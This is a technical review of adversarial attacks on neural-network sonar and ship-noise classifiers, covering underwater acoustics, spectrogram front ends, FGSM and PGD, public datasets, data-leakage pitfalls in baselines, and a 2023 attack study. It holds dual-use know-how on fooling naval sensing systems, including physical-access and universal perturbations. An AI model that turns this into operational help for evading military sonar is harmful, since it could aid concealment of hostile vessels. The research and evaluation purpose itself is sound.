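# Adversarial attacks on sonar and underwater acoustic target recognition

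## How a sonar classifier works and what an attack on it is

An adversarial attack on a sonar classifier is a deliberate change to the classifier's input, meant to make it give a wrong answer. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values that its developers tune on labelled examples until it labels new ones correctly. For sonar, the examples are recordings of ships, echoes from submerged objects, or images of the seabed that a computer makes from echoes. Navies, coastguards and ocean scientists want such programs because people otherwise have to do the job with headphones and charts. *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise* (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024) describes that manual work as slow, costly and prone to error.

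Most research on adversarial attacks concerns photographs and speech, and little has been done under water. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) lists four papers on attacks against sonar networks. It omits *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024), which works through an underwater example, so the true number was a little higher.

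### What the hydrophone picks up

Passive sonar uses a hydrophone (an underwater microphone), or an array of them, to pick up the sound that a target itself makes. It emits nothing, so it has the military advantage of not revealing its owner's position. Active sonar sends out a pulse and analyses the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the strength of the echo is a clue to what kind of object it is. Lower frequencies travel further but show less detail. Side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed on either side of a vehicle, and forward-looking sonar, which covers the water ahead, are both active.

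Take the passive case, with one hydrophone and one passing ship. Acousticians state the strength of the ship's sound in decibels (dB), which are a way of writing ratios. For a sound of pressure p the level is

L = 20 · log10(p / p0),

where the reference pressure p0 is one micropascal (1 µPa) under water. A sound with a tenth of the amplitude is therefore 20 dB lower, and because power goes as the square of amplitude it has a hundredth of the power. In air the reference is 20 µPa, so the same pressure gets a figure 26 dB higher in water, and underwater decibels do not compare directly with those of a concert or a jet engine. Hummel and colleagues put the source level, the strength referred to 1 m from the source, at about 140 dB for a small fishing vessel and about 195 dB for an oil tanker. That gap of 55 dB means a pressure amplitude some 560 times as great.

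Much less than this reaches the hydrophone. The passive sonar equation gives the signal-to-noise ratio there:

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG).

SL is the source level, TL is the transmission loss (how much the sound weakens on the way, in decibels), NL is the noise level of the sea, and AG is the gain from using an array, which is zero for a single hydrophone. If the fishing vessel's 140 dB sound loses 60 dB on the way, it arrives at 80 dB, which is 10 dB above a background noise of 70 dB. Transmission loss also weakens any sound that an attacker adds from a distance.

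Ship-radiated noise is the sound that a ship's propeller, machinery and hull put into the water, and a practised listener can distinguish its components. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator on the classical physical account of this noise. Engines and pumps vibrate at steady rates and produce tones, which are narrow lines in the spectrum at a fundamental frequency and its multiples. The turning shaft adds a series of lines at the shaft rate, and the propeller blades add another at the blade rate, which is the shaft rate times the number of blades. One simulated vessel, named *Celtic Explorer*, has five blades, a shaft that turns two to three times a second, and machinery fundamentals at 50 and 75 Hz. When its shaft turns at 2 Hz, its blade rate is 10 Hz.

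Besides tones, a ship produces broadband noise, which is spread over a wide range of frequencies. Its main source is cavitation, in which the propeller blades lower the water pressure so far that bubbles of vapour form and then collapse noisily. Hummel and colleagues attribute 80 to 85% of a ship's total noise to cavitation. *Modeling of Hydroacoustic Noise from Marine Propellers with Tip Vortex Cavitation* (2024) found in simulation that cavitation also strengthens peaks at low frequency, so tones and broadband noise are not cleanly separated.

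The roar also pulses, because each passing blade makes it swell. Zhang, Chen and colleagues model this by multiplying broadband noise by a train of pulses, one for each blade. Sonar analysts recover the rhythm with DEMON (detection of envelope modulation on noise). They filter the recording to one band of frequencies, trace its envelope (how its strength rises and falls), and compute the spectrum of that envelope. The lines in this spectrum give the shaft rate, the blade rate and the number of blades. *An Overview on Underwater Acoustic Passive Target Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2023), a review from China's Naval Submarine Academy, describes the number of blades as a particularly stable cue. This is plausible, since the number of blades stays the same when a captain changes the shaft rate.

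Other parts of a signature are less stable, and some vessels do not fit this description. *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) describes an electric underwater vehicle whose best-identified tones, near 5,556, 11,112 and 22,224 Hz, came from the motor's control electronics. Two groups of the vehicle's tones fell by roughly 8 to 14 dB as the load on the propeller decreased. Some classifiers take no input above 8,000 Hz, so they would miss the tones near 11,112 and 22,224 Hz.

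### From waveform to class scores

The hydrophone delivers a waveform, a long list of pressure values, which most classifiers process before using. The method in *Graph Embedding with Mel-spectrograms for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2025) is typical. It resamples the recording to 16,000 values a second, which limits it to frequencies below 8,000 Hz, and boosts the high frequencies by subtracting from each value 0.97 times the one before. It then cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, one starting every 10 milliseconds, tapers the ends of each frame, and computes its frequency content with a Fourier transform. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, which shows the sound's power by frequency and time.

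A Mel-spectrogram regroups the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, into bands that are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, use the common formula

Mel(f) = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700),

which maps 1,000 Hz to 1,000 and 8,000 Hz to about 2,840. The lowest eighth of the frequencies thus takes up more than a third of the scale. Overlapping triangular filters add up the content of each band, and the logarithm of each sum becomes one cell of the picture. With 128 filters, five seconds of sound (80,000 values) turn into a grid of 512 by 128 cells after some padding.

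Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which came from speech recognition, compress the Mel spectrogram further. A discrete cosine transform expresses each frame's column of Mel values as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine. Engineers usually keep only the first dozen or two coefficients, which describe the column's overall shape.

All of these steps discard information. A 25-millisecond frame cannot separate tones less than about 40 Hz apart (one divided by the frame's length), so machinery lines at 50 and 75 Hz merge and a 2 Hz shaft line is lost. The propeller's rhythm remains only as pulses of brightness along the time axis. Zhang, Chen and colleagues address this by giving their network a second spectrogram with long frames, for the tones, and a third made by DEMON.

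Researchers disagree on the best representation. With most of the networks that Xie and colleagues tried, Mel-spectrograms gave worse results than two alternatives, while one comparison in the review by Zhang, Da and colleagues favoured MFCCs. The choice matters to an attacker because a change that the front end discards cannot affect the label.

The spectrogram then goes to a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights over it. Each grid responds to a local pattern, such as a horizontal line. The network stacks many such layers, so that later ones combine the patterns found by earlier ones. In the network of Xie and colleagues, thirty seconds of sound start as 1,323,000 values and enter as a spectrogram of 1,200 by 399 cells. The first layer produces 64 filtered maps of 600 by 200 cells, and the last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 38 by 13. The network averages each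 map to get 512 numbers, and a final layer turns these into twelve scores, one for each class (tugboat, trawler, natural noise and so on).

Feng and colleagues instead use a Transformer. They divide their grid into 256 overlapping patches and turn each into a list of numbers. An operation called attention compares each patch with every other and mixes in information from those that match, so a pattern at the start of a clip can directly affect how the model processes one at the end. A further stage links each patch to its most similar neighbours. The output is again a set of class scores.

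In both designs a function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities,

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Some developers drop the fixed spectrogram and let training set the filters too. Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025), in *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, do this with one-second clips of raw waveform.

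### The calculated change

Developers train a network on a fixed set of recordings by adjusting the network to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 3 when it is 5%. An attack leaves the network unchanged and alters the recording to raise the loss. Almost every step from waveform to score is smooth enough for calculus, so an attacker who has the network can compute how a small change to each input value would affect the loss.

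For an input x with correct label y and a network f, an adversarial perturbation is a change δ that solves, at least approximately,

maximise Loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for some measure of size. The standard methods solve this by following the slope of the loss, either in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many small ones (projected gradient descent, PGD). The definition applies to sound with little change. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) applies it to signals arriving at an array of sensors, with the attacker's power as the budget.

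A small change can be enough to fool a classifier because its effects on many cells can add up. A simple linear classifier would multiply each of the 65,536 cells of that 512-by-128 grid by a weight and add up the results. If the attacker changes each cell in proportion to its weight, every change pushes the total the same way. Random noise of the same energy pushes the total up in some cells and down in others, so nearly all of its effect cancels. For n cells, the calculated change moves the total about √n times as far as typical random noise. Here that is 256 times, so the random noise would have to be about 48 dB stronger to have the same effect. Real networks are not linear, so the figure should not be taken literally for them, but the example explains why a classifier can tolerate a good deal of noise and still fail under a faint perturbation.

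An adversarial perturbation also differs from ordinary noise in that it is designed to mislead the classifier. *Advancing underwater acoustic target recognition via adaptive data pruning and smoothness-inducing regularization* (2023) added random Gaussian noise to recordings during training, a common way of making a classifier more robust. A classifier trained this way may cope well with the noise of a rough sea, but it has not been trained on noise designed to mislead it.

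A classifier can also fail without being attacked. The fixed-filter classifier that Elsborg and colleagues used as their benchmark dropped from about 94% accuracy to 84% when its recordings came from mixed distances. Aubard and colleagues show side-scan images with black lines across them, caused by a storm that lifted the sonar out of the water, and call this a natural adversarial scenario. The lines did make a detector miss a wall, but the term is unfortunate because nobody had calculated them to have that effect.

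Jamming is also deliberate, but it differs from an adversarial attack. A jammer raises the noise level until it drowns out the target's sound. This takes power but no knowledge of the classifier, and a human operator would notice it too. An adversarial perturbation can change the classifier's label while the operator still hears the ship clearly. In poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data, so the trained network is itself defective. The attacks defined above change only the input to a network that has not been corrupted in this way. A decoy presents a false target to the sonar as a whole, whether or not the sonar uses a neural network.

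### What a test must state

A claim that a classifier can be fooled means little unless the tester specifies what the attacker could do, starting with what the attacker could access. An attacker with logical access can directly alter the classifier's input, either the waveform or the spectrogram computed from it. An attacker with physical access can alter only the sensor's surroundings, in this case by emitting or reflecting sound.

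The gap between logical and physical access is wide. An early attack on speech recognition, described in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), worked on audio files but failed once a loudspeaker had played them across a room. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* reports that physical access can suffice in its underwater example, but its method had to include the equation for how sound travels. Someone with logical access, who can rewrite the data inside a ship's sonar, could perhaps rewrite the label as well, in which case they would not need a subtle perturbation. A logical-access result is therefore better read as a measurement of how fragile the classifier is than as a description of a likely attack.

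Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the model in full, while a black-box attacker knows at most its outputs. A black-box attacker can send the classifier many inputs and adjust each one based on the output. Alternatively, the attacker can use the outputs to train a copy, called a surrogate, and attack that, as *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes. The surrogate method relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to fool another. Both methods require the attacker to query the classifier, which is not normally possible with a foreign navy's sonar.

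A tester should also say whether the attacker knows the input. In their basic form, FGSM and PGD compute a separate change for each recording, so the attacker must already have the recording. An attacker playing a sound into the sea from a vessel does not have what the hydrophone will record over the next ten seconds. They would need something closer to a universal perturbation, which works on many inputs it was not computed for. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) studied these for audio classifiers, with logical access.

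An attacker may want to cause any error, a specific wrong classification, or a missed target. These goals differ in difficulty and consequence. For example, getting a tanker classified as a cargo ship achieves the first goal but would matter to few navies. If the classifier has a class for background noise, causing a missed target means getting the target assigned to that class. Systems that do more than classify can be attacked in other ways. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* considers attacks on the detection of a signal or the estimate of its direction.

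Published attack budgets, the limits on how much an attack may change the input, are hard to compare because their units depend on how the input is scaled. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) limits how much any single input value can change. On a spectrogram that stores natural logarithms of power, a limit of 0.1 of this kind allows each cell to change by about 0.4 dB, but if the developer rescales the spectrogram first, the same 0.1 corresponds to a different change in decibels.

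Other papers compare the perturbation's power with that of the signal or the noise. *T-ADD* (2025), on finding the direction of a source, uses the ratio of the clean signal's power to the perturbation's. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports the perturbation relative to the background noise, at ratios from −30 to −10 dB. Subtracting the signal-to-noise ratio in dB gives the ratio of perturbation to signal. If the perturbation is 10 dB below the noise and a ship's signal is 10 dB above it, the perturbation is 20 dB below the ship's signal, or a tenth of its amplitude. If the ship is distant and its signal is 10 dB below the noise, the same perturbation is as strong as the signal.

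The result of the test is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a classifier gets 840 of 1,000 clips right before the attack, and 210 of those 840 are still right afterward, the attack success rate is 630 out of 840, or 75%. Counting every wrong label after the attack would give 79%, because it would include the 160 clips that were wrong from the start. If the attacker wants the classifier to output a particular class, only errors into that class count.

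Last, the test needs a control. The tester adds random noise with the same energy as the perturbation to the same clips, at the same point in the chain, and counts the errors again. If the perturbation produces 75% errors and the noise 3%, the errors come from how the perturbation was calculated, not merely from its energy. If the noise produces 70%, the test has mostly shown that the classifier tolerates noise badly, which is a useful but different finding. Several random draws are better than one. It also helps to give the noise the same distribution over frequency as the perturbation, since white noise may have most of its energy where the classifier is insensitive. Without such a control, a high success rate is very hard to interpret, particularly when the perturbation is allowed to be large.

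### "Adversarial" without an attacker

Some papers in this field use the word "adversarial" but contain no attack. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise a ship regardless of its range, the water depth and the wind. The training alternated between two stages. In one, the network learned to identify both the ship's class and one of these conditions. In the other, it received random labels for the condition, which pushed its shared layers to discard information that would reveal the condition. This is called "adversarial learning" because the two stages have opposing aims. The network reached 80.95% accuracy over twelve classes on ordinary recordings. That result concerns robustness to recording conditions and doesn't show how the network would perform against a perturbation computed to make it fail.

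Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitation recordings and a second tries to tell them from real ones, can also be confused with attacks. Zhang, Da and colleagues review several that enlarge scarce training sets. Aubard and colleagues list four attack papers, but by their description one of these, the Noise Adversarial Network, adds noise to the data to make a detector more robust. Titles are therefore an unreliable way to identify attack studies. In an attack study, the methods section describes taking a trained classifier, computing a change to its input that would raise its loss, and counting the resulting errors.

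## Choosing recordings and obtaining a trustworthy baseline

Researchers outside navies normally have to train their own sonar classifier on public recordings before they can attack one. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered recordings is the baseline for judging attacks, because the attack success rate counts only the clips it classified correctly before the attack. Baselines in this field are often much too high, mainly because of how researchers divide their recordings between training and testing.

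### Recordings of ships

Most published work uses one of two datasets. ShipsEar, from 2016, holds 90 recordings from the waters near the port of Vigo in Spain, each lasting between 15 seconds and 10 minutes. Hummel and colleagues report that the water there is at most 45 m deep, that the ShipsEar team hung several hydrophones one above another, and that observers identified the vessels by eye. DeepShip, from 2021, contains about 16 times as much audio. It comes from the Strait of Georgia near Vancouver, where the observatory Ocean Networks Canada (ONC) keeps hydrophones at a depth of about 100 m. Its labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal in which a ship broadcasts its identity, type and position. DeepShip consists of stretches of sound recorded while AIS showed a single vessel within 2 km.

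Several later datasets were built the same way. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) and *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) each released thousands of hours of sound and compared their collection with earlier ones. Most of the figures below come from those two comparisons, and a dash marks a value they do not give.

| Dataset | Hours | Vessels | Classes | Site | Samples per second | Distance of ship | Source of labels |
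|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar (2016) | about 3 | – | 11 vessel types, plus noise | Vigo, Spain | 52,734 | – | Sight |
| DeepShip (2021) | 47 | 265 | 4 | Strait of Georgia, Canada | 32,000 | up to 2 km | AIS |
| VTUAD (2022) | 49 | 93 to 108 in each of three parts | 4, plus background | Strait of Georgia | 32,000 | up to 2, 3 or 4 km | AIS |
| QiandaoEar22 (2024) | 31 | – | 20 target labels | Qiandao Lake, China | – | – | – |
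| Oceanship (2024) | 121 | 892 | 15 | Strait of Georgia | 32,000 | up to 1.5 km | AIS |
| IARA (2025) | 130 | – | 34 types in 8 groups | Santos Basin, Brazil | – | – | – |
| UniqueShip (2026) | 3,437 | 4,218 | 11, plus background | Strait of Georgia | 32,000, reduced to 20,000 | up to 2 km | AIS |
| ONCship (2026) | 4,521 | – | 22 | Six ONC stations, British Columbia | 32,000 | up to 2 km | AIS |

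Neither comparison lists licences, so a tester who wants to publish altered recordings from an attack study has to get the terms from each dataset's host.

Published sampling rates for ShipsEar also differ. Hummel and colleagues give 22,050 Hz, while *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) gives 52,734 Hz, which fits better with hydrophones that cover frequencies up to 28 kHz. Reading the rate from the files is safest, because a program that treats a 52,734 Hz recording as a 22,050 Hz one shifts a 50 Hz tone down to 21 Hz.

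The available datasets are less varied than their number suggests. DeepShip, VTUAD, Oceanship and UniqueShip all draw on the same ONC hydrophones, and VTUAD's recordings (June to November 2017) fall inside DeepShip's period. If a network is trained on DeepShip and tested on VTUAD, the training and test data may therefore include the same ship recorded on the same day.

AIS labels also contain errors. A "no ship" label means only that no vessel was broadcasting nearby, and Hashemi and colleagues discarded background stretches longer than 22 hours because they found many ships in them. UniqueShip has 977 hours of background but ONCship has only 7.4, so ONCship is a poor choice for testing whether an attack can make a classifier mistake a ship for background.

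### Echoes and sonar images

Active sonar has much less public data. The oldest dataset, from 1988, contains about 210 echoes from mines and rocks, stored as lists of signal strengths.

Most of the other datasets consist of images. In *Histogram-Based Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Passive and Active Sonar Classification*, Mohammadi, Carreiro and colleagues (2025) used two sets of forward-looking sonar images of debris. For Watertank (2,627 images, 11 classes), the dataset's makers laid bottles, cans, tyres and valves on the floor of a tank and imaged them from several viewpoints. For Turntable (2,150 images, 12 classes), they kept the sonar still and rotated each object 360°. A fully retrained network reached 98.6% on Watertank and 97.5% on Turntable, and Mohammadi and colleagues give the controlled conditions as one reason the classes are so easy to separate. Neighbouring views of an object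 on a turntable also look nearly the same, so splitting the images randomly into training and test sets would make the task even easier.

Among the side-scan datasets that Aubard and colleagues list, SeabedObjects-KLSG has 1,190 images of wrecks, human bodies and mines, another has 1,170 images for mine detection, and SubPipe has 10,030 images of a pipeline. A detector trained on SubPipe scored 98% average precision on its training data but only 15% on images from another date, when the vehicle was at a different altitude. Part of that drop may be ordinary overfitting, since the 98% is a training figure, but the pipeline and its shadow also looked different in the second survey.

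### The missing military targets

Public datasets largely lack the targets that navies care about most, such as submarines. None of ONCship's 24 AIS labels is for submarines, and a dataset that depends on AIS is unlikely to include them, because a submerged submarine does not broadcast its position. Navies have their own recordings of submarines, but publishing them would help others find the vessels.

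ONCship has a "Military" label with 3,834 ten-second clips, which is about 10.7 hours of audio, or a third of one per cent of the labelled clips. The label does not distinguish a frigate from a supply vessel. More data is available for mines, although it usually shows stand-in objects. The largest ordnance set that Aubard and colleagues list has 74,437 sonar frames, all recorded in a pool. None of the 19 sets in their comparison has a class for submarine echoes.

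Attack studies on public data therefore nearly always use recordings of tugs, tankers, ferries and cargo ships, so we can only guess whether their results hold for submarines.

### How data leakage works

Suppose a researcher has ten five-minute recordings, five of tugs and five of cargo ships, each of a different vessel on a different day. Networks take short inputs, so the researcher cuts each recording into 60 five-second pieces, shuffles all 600, and puts 70% in the training set and 30% in the test set. A 2023 attack on spectrograms, described in the next section, uses the same proportions for its five-second segments.

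Each recording now supplies about 42 pieces for training and 18 for testing. For a test piece from the middle of a recording, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the five-second pieces next to it is in the training set. The training and test pieces from each recording also share the same ship, day, weather and equipment.

Every recording has features unrelated to the type of ship, such as rain on the surface, a distant dredger or an electrical hum. A network can memorise these features for ten recordings, along with each recording's label. It can then label all 180 test pieces correctly without having learned anything that tugs have in common. The researcher reports 100% accuracy, but the network would do no better than chance on an eleventh recording.

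Now suppose the researcher assigns seven whole recordings to training and three to testing. The fingerprints no longer help, and the network's accuracy drops to about 50%, which is what a user would get at sea.

But splitting by recording may not be enough. If recordings 3 and 8 are of the same tug, the network can memorise the whine of that tug's pump, so both recordings have to go on the same side of the split. The same applies if recordings 4 and 5 come from the same afternoon. If all ten come from one hydrophone, testing whether the network depends on the site requires recordings from elsewhere.

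A random split is even worse when the pieces overlap. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* uses 30-second pieces that overlap by 15 seconds, but keeps all the pieces of a recording on the same side of the split. With a random split, both neighbours of a test piece could be in the training set, and together they contain all of its audio.

A simple check for this kind of leakage is to label each recording by coin toss and retrain the network. After a random split of the pieces, the network can still score close to 100%, because it only has to memorize which recording got which label. After a split without leakage, it should average about 50% over several rounds of coin tosses.

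A valid split also shows how little independent evidence there is. The three test recordings in the example yield 180 pieces, but if the network misclassifies every piece from one ship, accuracy falls by a third. Real test sets also have few recordings. The ShipsEar split published in *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* has 21 test recordings for nine classes, and four classes (dredger, fishing boat, mussel boat and sailboat) have only one each. The paper reports that its method raised accuracy on dredgers and sailboats from under 50% to nearly 100%, but the improvement for each class was measured on a single recording.

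### How far accuracy falls

Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect by training the same network, an image transformer called Swin, on random splits and on grouped splits, which kept each vessel on a single side and each day's background together. They repeated each kind five times. With Mel-spectrograms as input, moving from random to grouped splits lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 58.8% on DeepShip, from 88.8% to 41.6% on the five-class 4 km part of VTUAD, and from 82.6% to 66.5% on a balanced five-class portion of UniqueShip.

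VTUAD comes with a ready-made split, which many researchers use to make their results comparable. Swin scored 89.3% on it, almost the same as on the random splits. Hashemi and colleagues think VTUAD's makers picked the test set at random from the one-second pieces, and the scores fit that explanation.

The random splits also made the results look more precise than they were. On UniqueShip, Swin's accuracy varied by 0.4 percentage points between random splits and by 1.2 points when vessels were held out. On DeepShip, the figures were 2.9 and 7.7 points. A second transformer, ViT, was more accurate than Swin on UniqueShip's random splits but less accurate when vessels were held out, although the held-out difference was small enough to be due to chance.

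Other studies support the same conclusion, but with weaker controls. Mohammadi and colleagues retrained one network on three datasets and got 60.0% on ShipsEar and 70.0% on DeepShip, both split by recording, against 96.3% on VTUAD's ready-made split. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the split can't explain the whole gap. Still, Elsborg and colleagues mention earlier results above 99% on both ShipsEar and DeepShip, and anyone who sees such a figure should ask how the researchers split the data. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* found that almost no earlier work had disclosed its split, and *DEMONet* (2024) reports the same problem. Both papers include file lists for ShipsEar and DeepShip that others can reuse.

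Recordings can also be split by date. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones, but about 40% of the test samples came from ships that were also in the training data. Cao and colleagues used the same date but also kept the training and test vessels separate, and their best network reached 62.45%. *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* (2025) compared three ways of splitting and found that separating the training and test recordings in time affected performance more than the amount of training data did.

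Training and test sets can sometimes share vessels legitimately. A coastguard may want to recognise particular ships that it has recorded before, and the fair test is then new voyages of known ships. Cao and colleagues tried this with 50 vessels, using recordings from voyages at least six hours apart, and the network named the right vessel more than 53% of the time, where guessing would give 2%. This also shows that a network can learn to recognise individual ships, which can raise its score when vessels leak into the test set. This ability doesn't seem to extend to unfamiliar ships. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026), a network had to match new passages of seven vessels that it had never trained on. It ranked the right vessel first for one query out of 17, and two retrained versions did so for none.

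Evidence on performance at new sites is thinner. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) trained networks on DeepShip and tested them on the passenger ships in ShipsEar, which were recorded at a distant site. A conventional network performed very poorly, while one adapted from a large speech model classified 80.31% of the five-second clips correctly. However, every test clip had the same correct answer, so a network that favours "passenger ship" for ambiguous clips would also score well. The test needs at least a second class before the score is very informative.

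Adding more hours of recordings from the same ships helps only a little. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points, while doubling the hours raised it by 0.8 to 1.3.

### What the learnable-filterbank study shows

Elsborg and colleagues make the most prominent claim of robustness to changed recording conditions for CATFISH, a classifier they published in 2025. Its front end has 96 Gabor filters, each responding to a band of frequencies, and training adjusts the centre and width of each band. A convolutional network processes the filters' output, and an attention step gives more weight to the informative parts of the result. The network can also take in measurements of the water's conductivity, temperature, depth, salinity and sound speed.

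The study used VTUAD, which has three scenarios. In the first, a clip counts as a ship if one vessel is within 2 km and no other is within 4 km, and as background if no ship is within 4 km. The second scenario uses 3 and 5 km, and the third uses 4 and 6 km. Mixing the scenarios caused the fixed-filter benchmark's drop of ten percentage points. CATFISH scored between 95.03% and 97.55% on each scenario alone and 96.63% on all three together.

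Elsborg and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Accuracy on the mixed scenarios was 91.59% with neither the attention step nor the water measurements, 96.23% with attention alone, and 96.32% with the water measurements alone. Using both made little further difference. In the 2 km scenario, roughly the 60 lowest-frequency filters responded differently to tugs and to background. In the 4 km scenario, only about the lowest ten did, as one would expect if high frequencies weaken more with distance.

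It is much less clear that the network works in conditions absent from its training data. All three scenarios appear in both the training and test data, and no experiment leaves one out of training. The scenarios' distance ranges also overlap, so a ship at 1 km can belong to all three. The labels may cause some of the benchmark's errors on the mixture. A ship at 3.9 km is labeled as a ship in the third scenario, while the first scenario's background may contain one at 4.1 km. The background class caused most of the confusion. The benchmark misclassified 14% of background clips as tugs, compared with only 2.2% for CATFISH.

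The bigger problem is that the study followed the original VTUAD benchmark, so its scores probably benefit from leakage too. Leakage might also explain why the water measurements help. Temperature and salinity change slowly, so they can indicate the date of a recording. If pieces of the same recording are on both sides of the split, the date helps the network identify the ship. Elsborg and colleagues think the measurements help the network adjust for conditions, which is also possible, and a split by vessel and day would settle the matter. Their results show that CATFISH beats a fixed-filter network on the same test, but not how it would perform with new ships or in other waters.

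### Why this matters for attack research

Suppose a network has learned to label any recording with a certain low hum as a cargo ship, because the hum was present on the days when most of the cargo ships passed. A faint perturbation that hides the hum will change the label. The attack's measured success is valid for that network, but a navy's classifier trained on other recordings would not be expected to depend on that hum. It may rely on other shortcuts, which this attack does not test.

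Leakage could also make a network look more robust than it is. The network may be unusually confident about a test clip that is nearly a copy of a training clip, so changing the label might take a larger perturbation. None of the studies that measured leakage also tested adversarial attacks, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

Leakage certainly changes which clips count toward the attack success rate. Out of 1,000 VTUAD clips, Swin would classify about 888 correctly after a random split and about 416 after a split by vessel. More than half of the clips counted after the random split may be included only because the network had learned to identify that particular ship.

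Leakage can also affect the attack. If a tester computes a universal perturbation on some pieces of a recording and tries it on other pieces of the same recording, the test does not show that the perturbation works on new recordings. A perturbation may also transfer between two networks because both learned the same hum from the same files. An attacker who builds a surrogate from their own recordings would not have that advantage.

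### A checklist for a usable baseline

The first three items are close to the rules that Hashemi and colleagues propose. The others follow from the problems above.

1. Split before cutting. Keep all pieces of a recording on one side, and all recordings of a vessel too, unless the aim is to recognise known vessels. In that case, separate the voyages.
2. Group background recordings by day. It is better to separate the ship recordings by day as well, which Hashemi and colleagues did not do and suggest as a next step.
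3. Publish the split as a list of files.
4. Take the background from the same hydrophone as the ships and process it in the same way. DeepShip's background class, according to Elsborg and colleagues, came from a different source, so a network could tell the two sources apart without detecting a ship at all.
5. Run the coin-toss check.
6. Test on a second site, with at least two classes. DeepShip and VTUAD do not count as two sites. Training the network to ignore recording conditions, which belongs with the defences, does not replace this test.
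7. Report accuracy for each class, with the number of vessels behind it, and repeat the whole procedure over several splits.
8. Compare the result with careful earlier work. On DeepShip's four classes, good networks have reached roughly 58 to 69% with vessels held out, and 70 to 80% with only recordings held out. A score of 95% calls for a second look at the split before anyone starts an attack.
9. Compute universal perturbations and train surrogates on vessels that do not appear in the test, and report the attack success rate by vessel as well as by clip.

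## Testing a ship-noise classifier by altering its spectrograms

A ship-noise classifier is easiest to attack by altering the spectrogram just before it enters the network. The attacker needs white-box knowledge of the network and software access to the system, but no equipment beyond a computer. The first published attack on ship-noise networks worked this way. Its main result is convincing, but I find several of its finer conclusions unconvincing.

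### FGSM and PGD

Both standard methods start from the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every cell of the spectrogram, how fast the loss rises as that cell's value rises. FGSM, the one-step method, keeps only the sign of each of these numbers and moves every cell by the same amount α:

x′ = x + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(f(x), y)).

The whole attack takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

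The linear classifier described earlier has 65,536 weights, one for each cell of its 512-by-128 spectrogram. Suppose each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If the attacker moves each cell by 0.06 in the direction of the gradient's sign, the score moves by 65,536 × 0.001 × 0.06, or about 3.9. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, the score typically moves by only √65,536 × 0.001 × 0.06, or about 0.015.

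Suppose the score is the lead of "tug" over "tanker" and starts at 3, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of a tug. The calculated change lowers the lead to about −0.9 and the probability to 28%. The change chosen by coin tosses leaves the probability at 95%.

A real network isn't linear, so the best direction changes as the spectrogram changes. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after each of its small steps:

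x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ Loss(f(x(t)), y)) ].

The operation Π limits each cell's change from its original value to at most δ. PGD often starts from a random point within that range, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Here α is only the step size, and δ is the perturbation budget. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.06, a cell that starts at its original value needs at least six steps to reach its limit. A report of a PGD result should state α, δ, the number of steps and the starting point.

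### The 2023 attack on ShipsEar and DeepShip

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, used both methods against four networks. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet18, which has shortcuts around its layers, and DenseNet169, which passes each layer's output to many later ones. The other two, STM and UATRT, were Transformers. STM has a standard design, and UATRT is a modified version that groups the spectrogram's patches in a hierarchy.

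The team cut the recordings into five-second segments and used 70% of them for training. ShipsEar gave 1,007 training and 433 test segments in five classes, one of them background noise. DeepShip gave 7,000 training and 3,000 test segments in four classes. The white-box attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

Without an attack, all four networks scored over 90% on ShipsEar and about 78% or more on DeepShip. Dividing the data by segment rather than by recording can cause the data leakage described earlier, so these baselines may overstate how well the networks perform. The baselines also depend heavily on the set-up. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, for example, reports 95.90% for ResNet18 on DeepShip.

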